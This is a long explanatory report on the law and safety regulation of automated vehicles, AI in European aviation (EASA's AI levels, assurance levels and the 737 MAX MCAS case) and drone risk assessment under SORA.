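If Anna is driving in town and hits a cyclist, the cyclist has to show that she drove negligently. Once the car is driving itself, the insurer is liable for any accident the car causes, even partly, and the cyclist doesn't have to prove anything about the software. The cyclist's own carelessness can still reduce the payment. Anna can also claim for her own injuries, unless the accident happened wholly because she negligently let the car start driving itself at an unsuitable moment. If she knowingly skipped a safety-critical update and that caused the crash, her policy may exclude her claim. The insurer would still have to pay the cyclist, but could then recover the money from Anna as far as the policy allows.

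After settling with the victim, the insurer can claim from anyone else liable for the accident, such as the carmaker. Under the 2018 Act, the victim therefore receives the money before the companies dispute who was at fault.

Anna keeps her immunity when the car issues a takeover request, which the 2024 Act calls a transition demand. The car must keep driving safely and legally until her time to take over runs out, and must then signal that the time is up. If Anna takes the wheel after five seconds and is heading for a barrier that no careful driver could avoid, she is still immune because the car created the danger.

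When the time runs out, she is responsible for the consequences of not taking control, according to the government's *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024). But the Act forbids courts to treat the car's behaviour as hers if she did not cause it. A prosecutor would presumably have to base the case on her sleeping through the alarm, not on how the car braked. If the authorisation required the car to reach the hard shoulder and it stopped in the lane instead, the company is responsible.

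It is less clear whether the 2018 Act still applies to the motorcyclist. The Act counts a car as driving itself only in a mode in which nobody controls it or needs to monitor it, and one could argue that Anna needed to monitor the car once the time had expired. Even if the Act doesn't apply, the motorcyclist probably loses little, because Anna's sleeping through the alarm looks like negligence and the same insurer would pay.

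### What a company can face

If Anna's car runs a red light at 08:30, neither she nor the company commits the offence. The government can order the company to correct the fault or compensate people. It can also impose a financial penalty on the company, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. Regulations may tie the maximum penalty to the company's turnover.

The company can commit a crime by giving the government false safety information or withholding information it has to provide. Individuals can also be guilty, including senior managers who agreed to the offence, and face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the missing information would have warned about. These offences concern decisions made months before a crash, which Arizona's criminal case over the Tempe crash did not address. They would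 apply to a company that knew its software could not predict people crossing the road away from a designated crossing and withheld this when the government required it.

The Act's offences for giving false safety information or withholding it would not apply to a company that honestly did not know of a problem. If its car then killed a pedestrian, nobody would have committed a driving offence. The general law of corporate manslaughter would still apply, but only to a gross failure in which senior management played a substantial part. Some bereaved families will find this hard to accept. But a financial penalty or a withdrawn authorisation seems better suited to such a case than convicting a company of careless driving because its neural network made a mistake its engineers could not have foreseen.

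### The law and the pilots in late 2026

The immunity and the authorisation scheme were not in force in the June 2026 text of the Act. The Secretary of State cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The government consulted on a draft until 9 September, and CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). techUK, the technology industry's trade body, says a consultation on the remaining rules should come around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*).

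The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) uses the standard of a careful and competent human driver, as the UN regulation does. Its ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and responding safely to the emergency services. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found the standard too low. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher one, and that exceeding the UN standard could delay cars that would save lives.

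It also rejected a numerical target, because small pilots could not produce enough data to test one. British roads see about five deaths per billion vehicle miles. By a rough calculation using the rule for failure-free tests, a maker would need about 600 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident of doing better. Even Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had analysed only 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*.

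Under one principle, a maker that relies on data from human drivers should use data that comes from comparable places and sufficiently represents British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Otherwise, a model that learns by imitating ordinary traffic will learn to speed as ordinary drivers do. The department left explainability out of the principles, saying that other parts of the rules could deal with it better.

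Meanwhile, the first paying passengers began riding on 3 September 2026, when Uber started a London service with cars that run on software from the British company Wayve. Transport for London (TfL) licensed the cars as ordinary minicabs, so a licensed driver must sit ready to intervene, as Vasquez had to in Tempe, and stays legally responsible while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

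The 2018 Act probably does not help anyone these cars injure. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, points out that the Act's no-fault rule requires a mode that nobody needs to monitor, and the safety driver is there to monitor. A cyclist hit by one of these cars may therefore have to prove that someone was at fault, which Anna's victim on the motorway would not have to do.

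A separate permit scheme has allowed trials without a driver since 15 May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage. The national government issues the permits and needs TfL's consent for taxi-like services, though TfL is taken to have consented if it does not respond within six weeks. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee called for the power to issue permits to move to TfL and doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). techUK replied that some of these concerns did not fully account for how proven the technology was. A few weeks later California barred Waymo from its freeways after several of the company's cars had driven into a construction zone. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026 and is now not expected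 to do so before 2027.

### Objections to the Act

Lawyers complain that the Act leaves too much open, and Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* calls it "light on detail". The immunity covers offences arising from the way the car is driven, but the Act gives only a few examples. Using indicators and lights counts as driving, while the driver's condition and qualifications do not. It is unclear whether holding a phone counts. The official commentary says that there are too many traffic offences to list, that courts will decide the doubtful cases, and that ministers can amend older traffic laws to settle them in advance. That is a fair defence of the drafting, but it leaves drivers unsure whether they may reply to a text message.

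A more serious problem is that in a criminal trial, Anna would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no takeover request had expired. The evidence is in the car's data, which is likely to be held by the company, and the company has an interest in showing that she was driving. The Act lets ministers require companies to share data, and mentions public authorities, manufacturers and insurers as recipients, but not the person in the seat. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes access to this data as one of the most significant issues even for insurers, who have far more influence than a defendant.

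One reply is that people who claim an immunity usually have to show that it applies. Anna also has a lighter burden on one point under the Act. If she can produce some evidence that the car mishandled her failure to respond, the prosecution must disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt. Ministers could remove most of the remaining unfairness by giving users a right to the data.

The length of the takeover period is also undecided. *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, by lawyers at Slaughter and May, lists a minimum period among the government's proposals. The Act requires enough time for the user to prepare and take control, and a signal that users with disabilities can perceive. If the period were long enough for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, the car would have to drive itself for a long stretch of motorway. With a shorter period, some users would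 lose their immunity while still trying to respond.

### Germany, the Vienna Convention and EU product liability

Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017 and again in 2021. The 2017 rules allow a driver to look away while the car drives itself, but that person remains the driver and must take over on request or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer cope. The British user-in-charge has no general duty to notice such circumstances before a request.

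Germany's 2021 law allows vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas. It requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes when stuck. The supervisor need not watch continuously. The vehicle's keeper, who is liable for damages as with any German car, must make sure someone fills this role. British law gives the equivalent job to a licensed operator, which can be a company. The German arrangement makes it easier to identify who should have acted, but it also gives the role to an individual, whom Elish would expect to be blamed.

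Both countries belong to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets this requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, and it does not specify who is responsible. If Anna drives on to Calais, French law determines whether she may look away from the road.

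The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for defects, including those that arise from updates under their control. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. That should help an insurer who has paid a victim and must explain why a neural network swerved. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where it is doubtful whether software on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Anna's insurer would have to pay the victim as promptly as a German one, but could find it harder to recover the money from the company that wrote the software.

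## European aviation: AI levels set by the human's role

European aviation has not gone as far as the British Act, under which a company will answer for the driving once nobody has to watch the road. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, began with AI that helps a pilot or an air traffic controller who stays accountable. It did not publish draft guidance on AI that works with the human far away or absent until June 2026.

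EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the person keeps. It developed the scheme in a series of concept papers, written ahead of binding rules, that set out what it expects to ask of applicants. The second issue, from March 2024, covers only machine learning models that have stopped learning by the time of approval.

### Who decides and who can step in

EASA starts from the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and adds authority, the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The 2024 issue had no Level 0. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, includes a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

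| Level | Question that separates it from the level below | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | not applicable | sorting recorded radio calls for yearly statistics |
| 1A, augmentation | Does somebody use the output directly? | full | predicting for a controller how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B, assistance | Does it help that person choose what to do? | full | suggesting a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
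| 2A, cooperation | Does it decide or act automatically? | full | continuing an automatic landing, which the pilot can break off |
| 2B, collaboration | Does it have some authority of its own? | partial | a virtual co-pilot that shares the work with a reduced crew and talks to them |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Does the person override it only when safety requires, after an alert? | limited | flying a fleet of drones, where a remote supervisor can end one flight after an alert |
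| 3B, unsupervised automation | Is there nobody to step in? | none | flying an aircraft with no pilot on board or on the ground |

At Level 2A, the designers fix the division of tasks in advance, and the pilot can check every decision and override every action. At Level 2B, the system makes some decisions itself, and it and the pilot must be able to communicate because they redistribute tasks during the flight. In one of EASA's examples, the AI manages speed during a descent while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim and "does not interfere" with the throttles. EASA also insists that a Level 2 pilot can intervene in every action, so the pilot must stay ready to take over throttles they normally leave alone.

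The step from 2B to 3A resembles the one between SAE Levels 2 and 3 for cars, which is where responsibility moves to a company in Britain. EASA has no equivalent rule. It considers accountability for the operation unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, where it stays with the person at the controls, and said in 2024 that Level 3 would need separate thought. The questions for applicants that EASA suggests in its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities still include who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

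### Rules for assigning a level

EASA assigns AI levels only to systems that contain a machine-learning model. Some small aircraft already have an emergency function that lands them automatically if the pilot is incapacitated. EASA's scheme does not classify this function because it runs on conventional software, even though there may be no licensed pilot awake to supervise it.

Each system has a single permanent level, the highest it reaches in any of its tasks. A learned assistant that suggests new routes during the cruise and sets the flaps automatically before landing would be Level 2A for the whole flight, whereas the SAE levels would treat the two features separately. The single level describes the pilot's job at a given moment less exactly, but EASA uses it to determine what evidence the developer must produce. Applicants must classify the whole task that the person shares with the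 system, because splitting it into small functions would isolate some that nobody supervises and make the level too high.

The line between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear than it looks in the table. EASA's overview puts a system at Level 1 if the user carries out all the actions. A later note allows some automatic action at Level 1, depending on how people will use the system, and calls that action irrelevant to the classification. But EASA also assigns to 2A a system that only carries out what the pilot has decided, such as configuring the aircraft for an approach. Two manufacturers could therefore class similar products differently. EASA's rule is that an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level.

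### Assurance levels A to E

The AI level does not measure how much harm a failure would do. Aviation had a scale for that long before machine learning, the development assurance level, which runs from A for the most dangerous failures to E for harmless ones. For large aeroplanes the scale looks like this:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Software objectives |
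|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | minor: slight effects that the crew can easily handle | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
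| E | none | no limit | 0 |

The probability limits apply to the failure as a whole, including hardware causes. For conventional software, engineers instead meet the objectives that DO-178C, the standard aviation authorities accept for airborne software, sets for its level. Air traffic control has its own scale of software assurance levels, from 1 (the strictest) to 4.

EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality. A network that estimates airspeed and displays it would be only Level 1A, because it gives information and the pilot does everything else. But a wrong, plausible airspeed on every display could make a crew stall the aircraft, so the network could need assurance level A or B. An assistant that changes radio frequencies by itself would be Level 2A, and after a mistake the crew would usually need a few seconds to find the right controller.

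### The 737 MAX and the pilots Boeing assumed

Unlike an ASIL, an aviation class has no separate rating for controllability. Engineers instead make assumptions about the crew when they decide how bad a failure would be. A failure that could be catastrophic if uncorrected may be only major if pilots can be expected to correct it.

MCAS, the software that forced down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, contained no AI. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as a major hazard. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the movement immediately, pull back on the control column, trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and follow a memorised procedure if that was not enough.

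Boeing counted on pilots responding within about four seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, and that Boeing had classed such a slow response as catastrophic in its own documents. The NTSB found that in the simulator tests behind the hazard class, Boeing had moved the stabiliser but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of that fault, including a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

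On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots countered it repeatedly before they lost control, and the crash killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but at their speed they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

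Certification rules do not let a single failure cause a catastrophe, yet MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond late, it would have had to class the hazard as catastrophic and use more than one sensor.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, the US regulator. It wanted Boeing to reassess the aircraft, taking into account all the alerts pilots might receive at once, and other manufacturers to check their own designs for the same assumption. It asked the FAA to work with human-factors specialists on ways to validate assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and then to add those methods to its rules. It also wanted standards for tools that help crews identify the most important of several alerts. Indonesia's investigators recommended that Boeing design for a wider range of pilots. When the FAA let the aircraft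 fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and activated only once per event, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator.

A learned function would make this kind of assumption harder to check. Testers can reproduce a faulty sensor together with its alerts, but they cannot list every input that could cause a network to make an error. EASA's 2024 paper does not change the principles of hazard classification, but it asks applicants to validate their assumptions and involve users in testing. These steps would have helped with MCAS only if the tests had included the right fault.

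### What evidence the two scales require

EASA's 2024 paper lists many objectives and marks each one by assurance level and AI level. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant must satisfy an objective, must satisfy it with an independent check, or may skip it. Depending on the AI level, an objective applies from 1A, 1B or 2A upwards, or only at 2B. Every applicant must analyse safety, information security and ethics in full. The ethical assessment covers the risks that users will rely too much on the system and lose their own skills, which Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

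Suppose a company develops a network that finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilot where it is, classified at Level 1A and assurance level C. The most novel part of the evidence is learning assurance, which EASA uses instead of tracing each piece of code to a requirement. The company has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

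It starts with the operational design domain, which for this network might include runway widths, approach angles, daylight and visibility. The company collects images that represent this domain and separates them into sets for training, tuning and final testing. It then estimates two errors. The in-sample error, E_in, is the error on the images it trained with. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the error to expect in service, and the difference between them is the generalisation gap:

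E_out = E_in + generalisation gap

If the network misses the runway in 2 of every 10,000 training images, and the company can show that the miss rate on new images is at most 8 in 10,000 higher, it has to plan for 10 misses in 10,000. EASA wants the company to add that margin to its performance requirements.

The result is an average. If dusk accounts for 5 per cent of the images and all the misses, the network fails on one dusk image in 50. EASA therefore asks developers to look for regions of the domain where errors cluster, and then to restrict the system's use or change the design. Engineers must also convert misses per image into a probability of failure that a safety assessment can use. EASA acknowledges that this conversion is challenging and needs more research.

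More data can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, such as a training set without snow-covered runways, but uncertainty from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, will partly remain. The company also has to detect when camera input falls outside the domain and have a safe response ready. Detecting such input is fairly easy for a handful of numbers but much harder for images, which have no simple boundary to check.

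The explanation an AI system should give depends mainly on who needs it. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators may need to know how the network reached a result. A pilot on final approach needs only a little information, such as the system's confidence level and whether it is operating outside its limits, early enough to use it.

If the company connects the network to the autopilot so that the aircraft follows the detected runway by itself, the system becomes Level 2A, and the company must meet more human-factors objectives. It has to make clear to the pilot which tasks the machine is performing, help the pilot notice mistakes, and show in user trials that the machine's representation of the situation matches the pilot's understanding. If the system replaces one of two pilots, the procedures must be at least as effective as they were with two people checking each other.

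The same change would probably raise the assurance level too, because an error in reading the runway would now move the aircraft. If the company cannot meet all the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, EASA may accept an additional safeguard, such as a conventional monitor that switches the network off and hands over to a traditional backup. Such a safeguard cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

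### Where EASA draws the line

If the change raised the network to level B, EASA would not approve it for now. The 2024 paper excludes learned components at assurance levels A and B, because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not exist yet. A network trained without labelled examples can only be level D. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes build a function from two independent components, each at a lower level than the function itself, but EASA does not allow this reduction for learned components.

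EASA's limit is stricter in air traffic control. It excludes software assurance level 2 there but accepts level C on aircraft, although its list of objectives puts the two levels in the same column.

Caution at the highest AI levels seems right. If a learned component alone had to meet the limit for catastrophic failures, showing by testing that it did would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or decades of flying by the world's airliners. Level A software does not need such tests because engineers can trace and review it, which they cannot do in the same way with a neural network.

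The draft third issue of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comments, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, the draft also covers large language models, under strict criticality limits.

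According to mefby, the draft offers two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human overseer. Delegated oversight avoids the need to keep a person alert, but the independent system needs its own assurance and may miss the same things as the system it monitors if developers train both on similar data.

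The draft would also let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system has a "net safety benefit", meaning that it makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument is that conventional certification considers only what happens when a system fails and ignores the accidents it prevents. But the benefit depends on the system working as its maker claims, and a lower assurance level means weaker evidence that it does.

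### From concept papers to rules

The concept papers are not binding, but by May 2023 EASA was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product. Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approval might be for runway overrun alerts, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Both would be at the low end of the scale if they only inform the crew.

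On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications are general and do not change the rules for any one part of aviation. Consultation lasted three months, and Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each domain. EASA's list of its recent AI work for the September conference included NPA 2025-07 and the draft third issue but no second proposal.

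The second stage is much larger than the first. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks to amend, including those for aircraft design, pilot licensing, air traffic control, drones and aerodromes. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, this stage runs until 2027. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

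### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions in Europe, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority. It warned against any framework that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", where safety is critical. In December 2025, ECA and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, set out their demands in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They ask that an AI system only offer options, along with how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot would choose one, or none, and start any action.

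On EASA's scale, the pilots would accept Levels 1A and 1B, and perhaps a 2A system that carries out their decisions. They would reject a system that decides for itself, such as the virtual co-pilot at 2B.

Their strongest argument is that when a pilot and a system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and pilots may start making choices that protect them from blame when another choice would be safer. This concern applies to EASA's level 2B, where the pilot has only partial authority but remains accountable for the operation. EASA can answer that the pilot may still override any action, but the experiments on supervised driving showed that people who can intervene do not always notice in time that they should. The pilots' principle that people who remain accountable need a matching degree of control seems sound, but it does not necessarily exclude 2B, because a regulator could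 also satisfy it by reducing the pilot's accountability for what the system decides.

The pilots also consider "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken strictly, this would exclude most neural networks, even for detecting a runway. EASA expects that engineers will not always be able to understand these systems well enough, and relies on learning assurance, monitoring and backups to compensate. It told Halldale that its proposal deliberately limits how critical AI systems may be at first and prevents them from learning in service, while letting lower-risk uses move faster. For a runway detector that only advises the pilot, EASA's approach seems more sensible, since the pilot can compare its output with the view through the windscreen. The pilots' demand is more convincing for a system that acts rather than advises.

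EASA's approach seems more sensible for a runway detector that only advises the pilot, since the pilot can compare its output with the view through the windscreen. The pilots' demand is more convincing for a system that acts rather than only advising.

Pilots' unions also have an interest in how many pilots an aircraft carries, and the virtual co-pilot is an example from a cockpit with fewer of them. Smaller crews have become less likely for now. EASA commissioned a study of flying airliners with fewer pilots, and Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports the ECA's view that the study's final report shows the single-pilot concept is not ready.

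### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, did not create a scale of AI levels. The FAA planned to work within existing safety requirements, starting with lower-risk uses and moving up as experience accumulates. The roadmap mainly distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service and needs a different kind of assurance.

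The FAA also warned against personifying AI, and wanted engineers to treat it as a tool, with responsibility resting on people. EASA uses terms that suggest a colleague, such as teaming and collaboration, although it notes that a machine has only a representation of the situation, not situation awareness, and says it uses the human term for ease of reading. The wording could matter after an accident. If the AI is treated as a tool, investigators will look at the people who built, approved and used it. Calling it a team member makes it easier to say that the machine made the decision, even though a machine cannot be held responsible for one. The pilots' associations are closer to the FAA, since they want an AI system to have no more authority or liability than any other aircraft system.

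## Drone operations: risk classes set by who is below and what is nearby

Europe's main method for assessing drone flights, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), classifies the operation, so the same drone can be in a low class over a wheat field and a high one over a town. Airliner software, by contrast, keeps its assurance level wherever the aircraft flies. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, wrote SORA with help from staff of drone companies such as Wing and Zipline. JARUS (2024) designed version 2.5 for all levels of automation, and the class does not depend on whether the drone uses AI.

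### Open, specific and certified

EU rules divide drone flights into three categories. The open category is for low-risk flights, which need no prior authorisation but must stay within 120 metres of the ground. *UAS operations in the open and specific categories* (2020), a British copy of the EU rules, divides this category into three subcategories, which differ in flight limits, pilot requirements and the drone's technical features. The certified category is for flights that carry people, or dangerous goods that pose a high risk to others, and regulators treat it much like crewed aviation.

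The specific category covers flights that fall between the open and certified categories, such as parcel deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. The operator needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. For some common kinds of flight, regulators have published a standard scenario or a ready-made risk assessment. For the rest, operators normally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

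EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the EU's text of SORA 2.5, but EASA (2025) also left version 2.0 in force. Civil Aviation Authority Norway set 31 March 2026 as the last day for new applications under version 2.0 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some drones there may fly under version 2.0 into 2028.

### The safety target

SORA's target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, the target is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots look out for each other, and fewer than one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does. The targets exclude people who take part in the operation, such as a film crew on the ground, who accept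 their own risk.

A drone operation is either in control or out of control. Loss of control includes crashes, flights that leave the approved area, and any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence". The risk to people below is the rate at which the operator loses control times the chance that a loss of control kills someone. The ground risk class roughly estimates that chance, and the assurance level limits the rate of loss of control.

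### The ground risk class

The operator looks up the initial class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below:

| People per km² | up to 1 m and 25 m/s | up to 3 m and 35 m/s | up to 8 m and 75 m/s | up to 20 m and 120 m/s | up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none except participants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
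| under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA | outside SORA | outside SORA |

Size means the wingspan, or the distance between blade tips on a drone with several rotors. Speed means the drone's maximum speed, even if the operator promises to fly slowly. Population density means the highest density anywhere under the flight area or in a buffer around it, which is normally at least as wide as the drone's maximum flight height. A delivery route over ten kilometres of fields and one village therefore gets the village's class.

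Most rows have ten times as many people as the row above and a class one higher, so the classes are logarithmic, like the ratings in ISO 26262. A measure that removes about 90 per cent of the risk lowers the class by one. The operator can lower the class by one or two points because roofs protect most of the people below, one or two for restricting when and where the drone flies, one for watching the ground during flight, and one or two for softening the impact, for instance with a parachute. The number of points depends on the strength of the measure and the quality of the evidence for it. A parachute can also increase the risk, because wind may carry the drone further and the operator may need a wider buffer that takes in more houses.

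If the final ground risk class is above 7, the flight is too dangerous for SORA, and the operator has to change the flight or consider the certified category.

### The air risk class

The air risk class runs from a, where a drone rarely meets a crewed aircraft, to d, where the risk of collision is greatest. It depends on the altitude, whether controllers manage the airspace, whether an airport is nearby, and whether the land below is urban or rural. An operator can argue for a lower class, for example by flying only at quiet times.

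If the pilot can see the drone, or has observers who can, the class drops by one at this step, though never to class a. EASA also accepts the pilot's or observers' eyesight as protection against collisions in every class. If nobody can see the drone, the operator needs a system that detects and avoids other aircraft, with performance requirements that rise from class b to d.

The credit for human eyesight looks generous. EASA assumes that an observer can see traffic up to about 3.7 km away and allows up to 15 seconds for a message to reach the pilot. A light aircraft at 60 m/s and a drone at 30 m/s flying towards each other cover that distance in 41 seconds, so the pilot could have as little as 26 seconds left to react.

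### Assurance levels I to VI

The two classes together give the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL):

| Air class | Final ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

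Suppose a company delivers parcels with a drone that has a 2.5-metre wingspan and a top speed of 30 m/s. The drone flies over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, then over a suburb with fewer than 5,000. Assume the air risk class is b in both places.

| | Farmland | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground class | 4 | 6 |
| SAIL without reductions | III | V |
| Reductions | parachute, 1 point | parachute, 1 point; roofs, 1 point |
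| Final ground class | 3 | 4 |
| SAIL with reductions | II | III |
| SAIL with reductions if the air class is c | IV | IV |

Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept a statement from the drone's designer that the design meets the requirements. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the design, and at V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as an airliner does. Because the parachute and the roofs lower the operation from SAIL V to III, the company's drone doesn't need a type certificate. It still doesn't need one if the suburb's airspace is in class c, but EASA then has to verify the design.

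A designer may also use flight tests as evidence, with at least 30 hours at SAIL I, 300 at II and 3,000 at III, all without a loss of control. By the same statistical rule that applies to failure-free tests of a learned component, 3,000 hours support a rate below one loss of control per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the target of one death per million hours allows no more than one loss of control in 1,000 to kill somebody. With ten times as many people below, the drone must lose control a tenth as often, which is why the SAIL rises with the ground class. The same progression would require 30,000 hours at SAIL IV and 300,000 at V, and EASA does not consider this method feasible from SAIL IV upwards.

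### What is nearby

A drone that loses control may fly beyond the fields, so the operator also has to consider the surrounding area within the distance it could cover in three minutes at top speed, or within 5 km if that is farther. For the delivery drone, the distance is 5.4 km. The operator checks the average population in that area and whether there are any large outdoor crowds within 1 km of the flight area.

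These checks determine how reliably the drone must stay inside its area. A lower SAIL leads to a stricter requirement, because the operator has had to prove less about keeping the drone under control. If the farmland lies beside an open-air concert with 60,000 people, the delivery drone at SAIL II needs the highest grade of containment, and EASA would have to verify that it leaves its area less than once in 10,000 hours. At SAIL III the medium grade is enough, with a limit of once in 1,000 hours.

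### Pilots, procedures and protection against mistakes

The SAIL sets how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. At low robustness, a declaration is usually enough. Medium robustness normally requires supporting evidence, and at high robustness the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. Some of the objectives in EASA's version show how the work is divided:

| Objective | SAIL I | SAIL III | SAIL V |
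|---|---|---|---|
| Sound procedures that the crew follows | low | high | high |
| Trained crew | low | medium | high |
| Crew fit to operate | low | medium | high |
| Automatic protection of the flight from human error | not required | low | high |
| Safe recovery from human error | not required | low | medium |
| Controls and displays that suit the crew | not required | low | medium |
| Design for safety and reliability | not required | low | high |

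At SAIL I, nine of the 17 objectives are not required, and most of those concern the drone's design. The eight that are required mainly concern people, procedures and upkeep. As the risk grows, the objectives also call for automation, largely to protect the flight from pilot errors, for instance by refusing a command that would make the drone stall. No objective deals specifically with software errors, which fall under the general objective on safety and reliability.

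The operator is responsible for the safety of the operation and for showing that it meets every objective, even where the evidence comes from the drone's designer. For each flight, the operator names one remote pilot in command, who is in charge of the flight's safety. EASA accepts that this pilot may be unable to intervene if the drone is highly automated. Blaming the pilot for a crash would then make little sense, and the operator would have to bear operational responsibility.

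SORA does not settle liability. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) also leaves it aside, because JARUS considers that liability depends on each country's legal system, history and acceptance of risk.

### JARUS's levels of automation

JARUS covered automation in a separate document, *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023), which gives a common way to assess the automation of individual functions and its effect on safety. The scale runs from manual operation at Level 0 through assisted operation, task reduction, supervised automation and management by exception to full automation at Level 5. In management by exception, the system does the work and a person steps in when it reports a problem.

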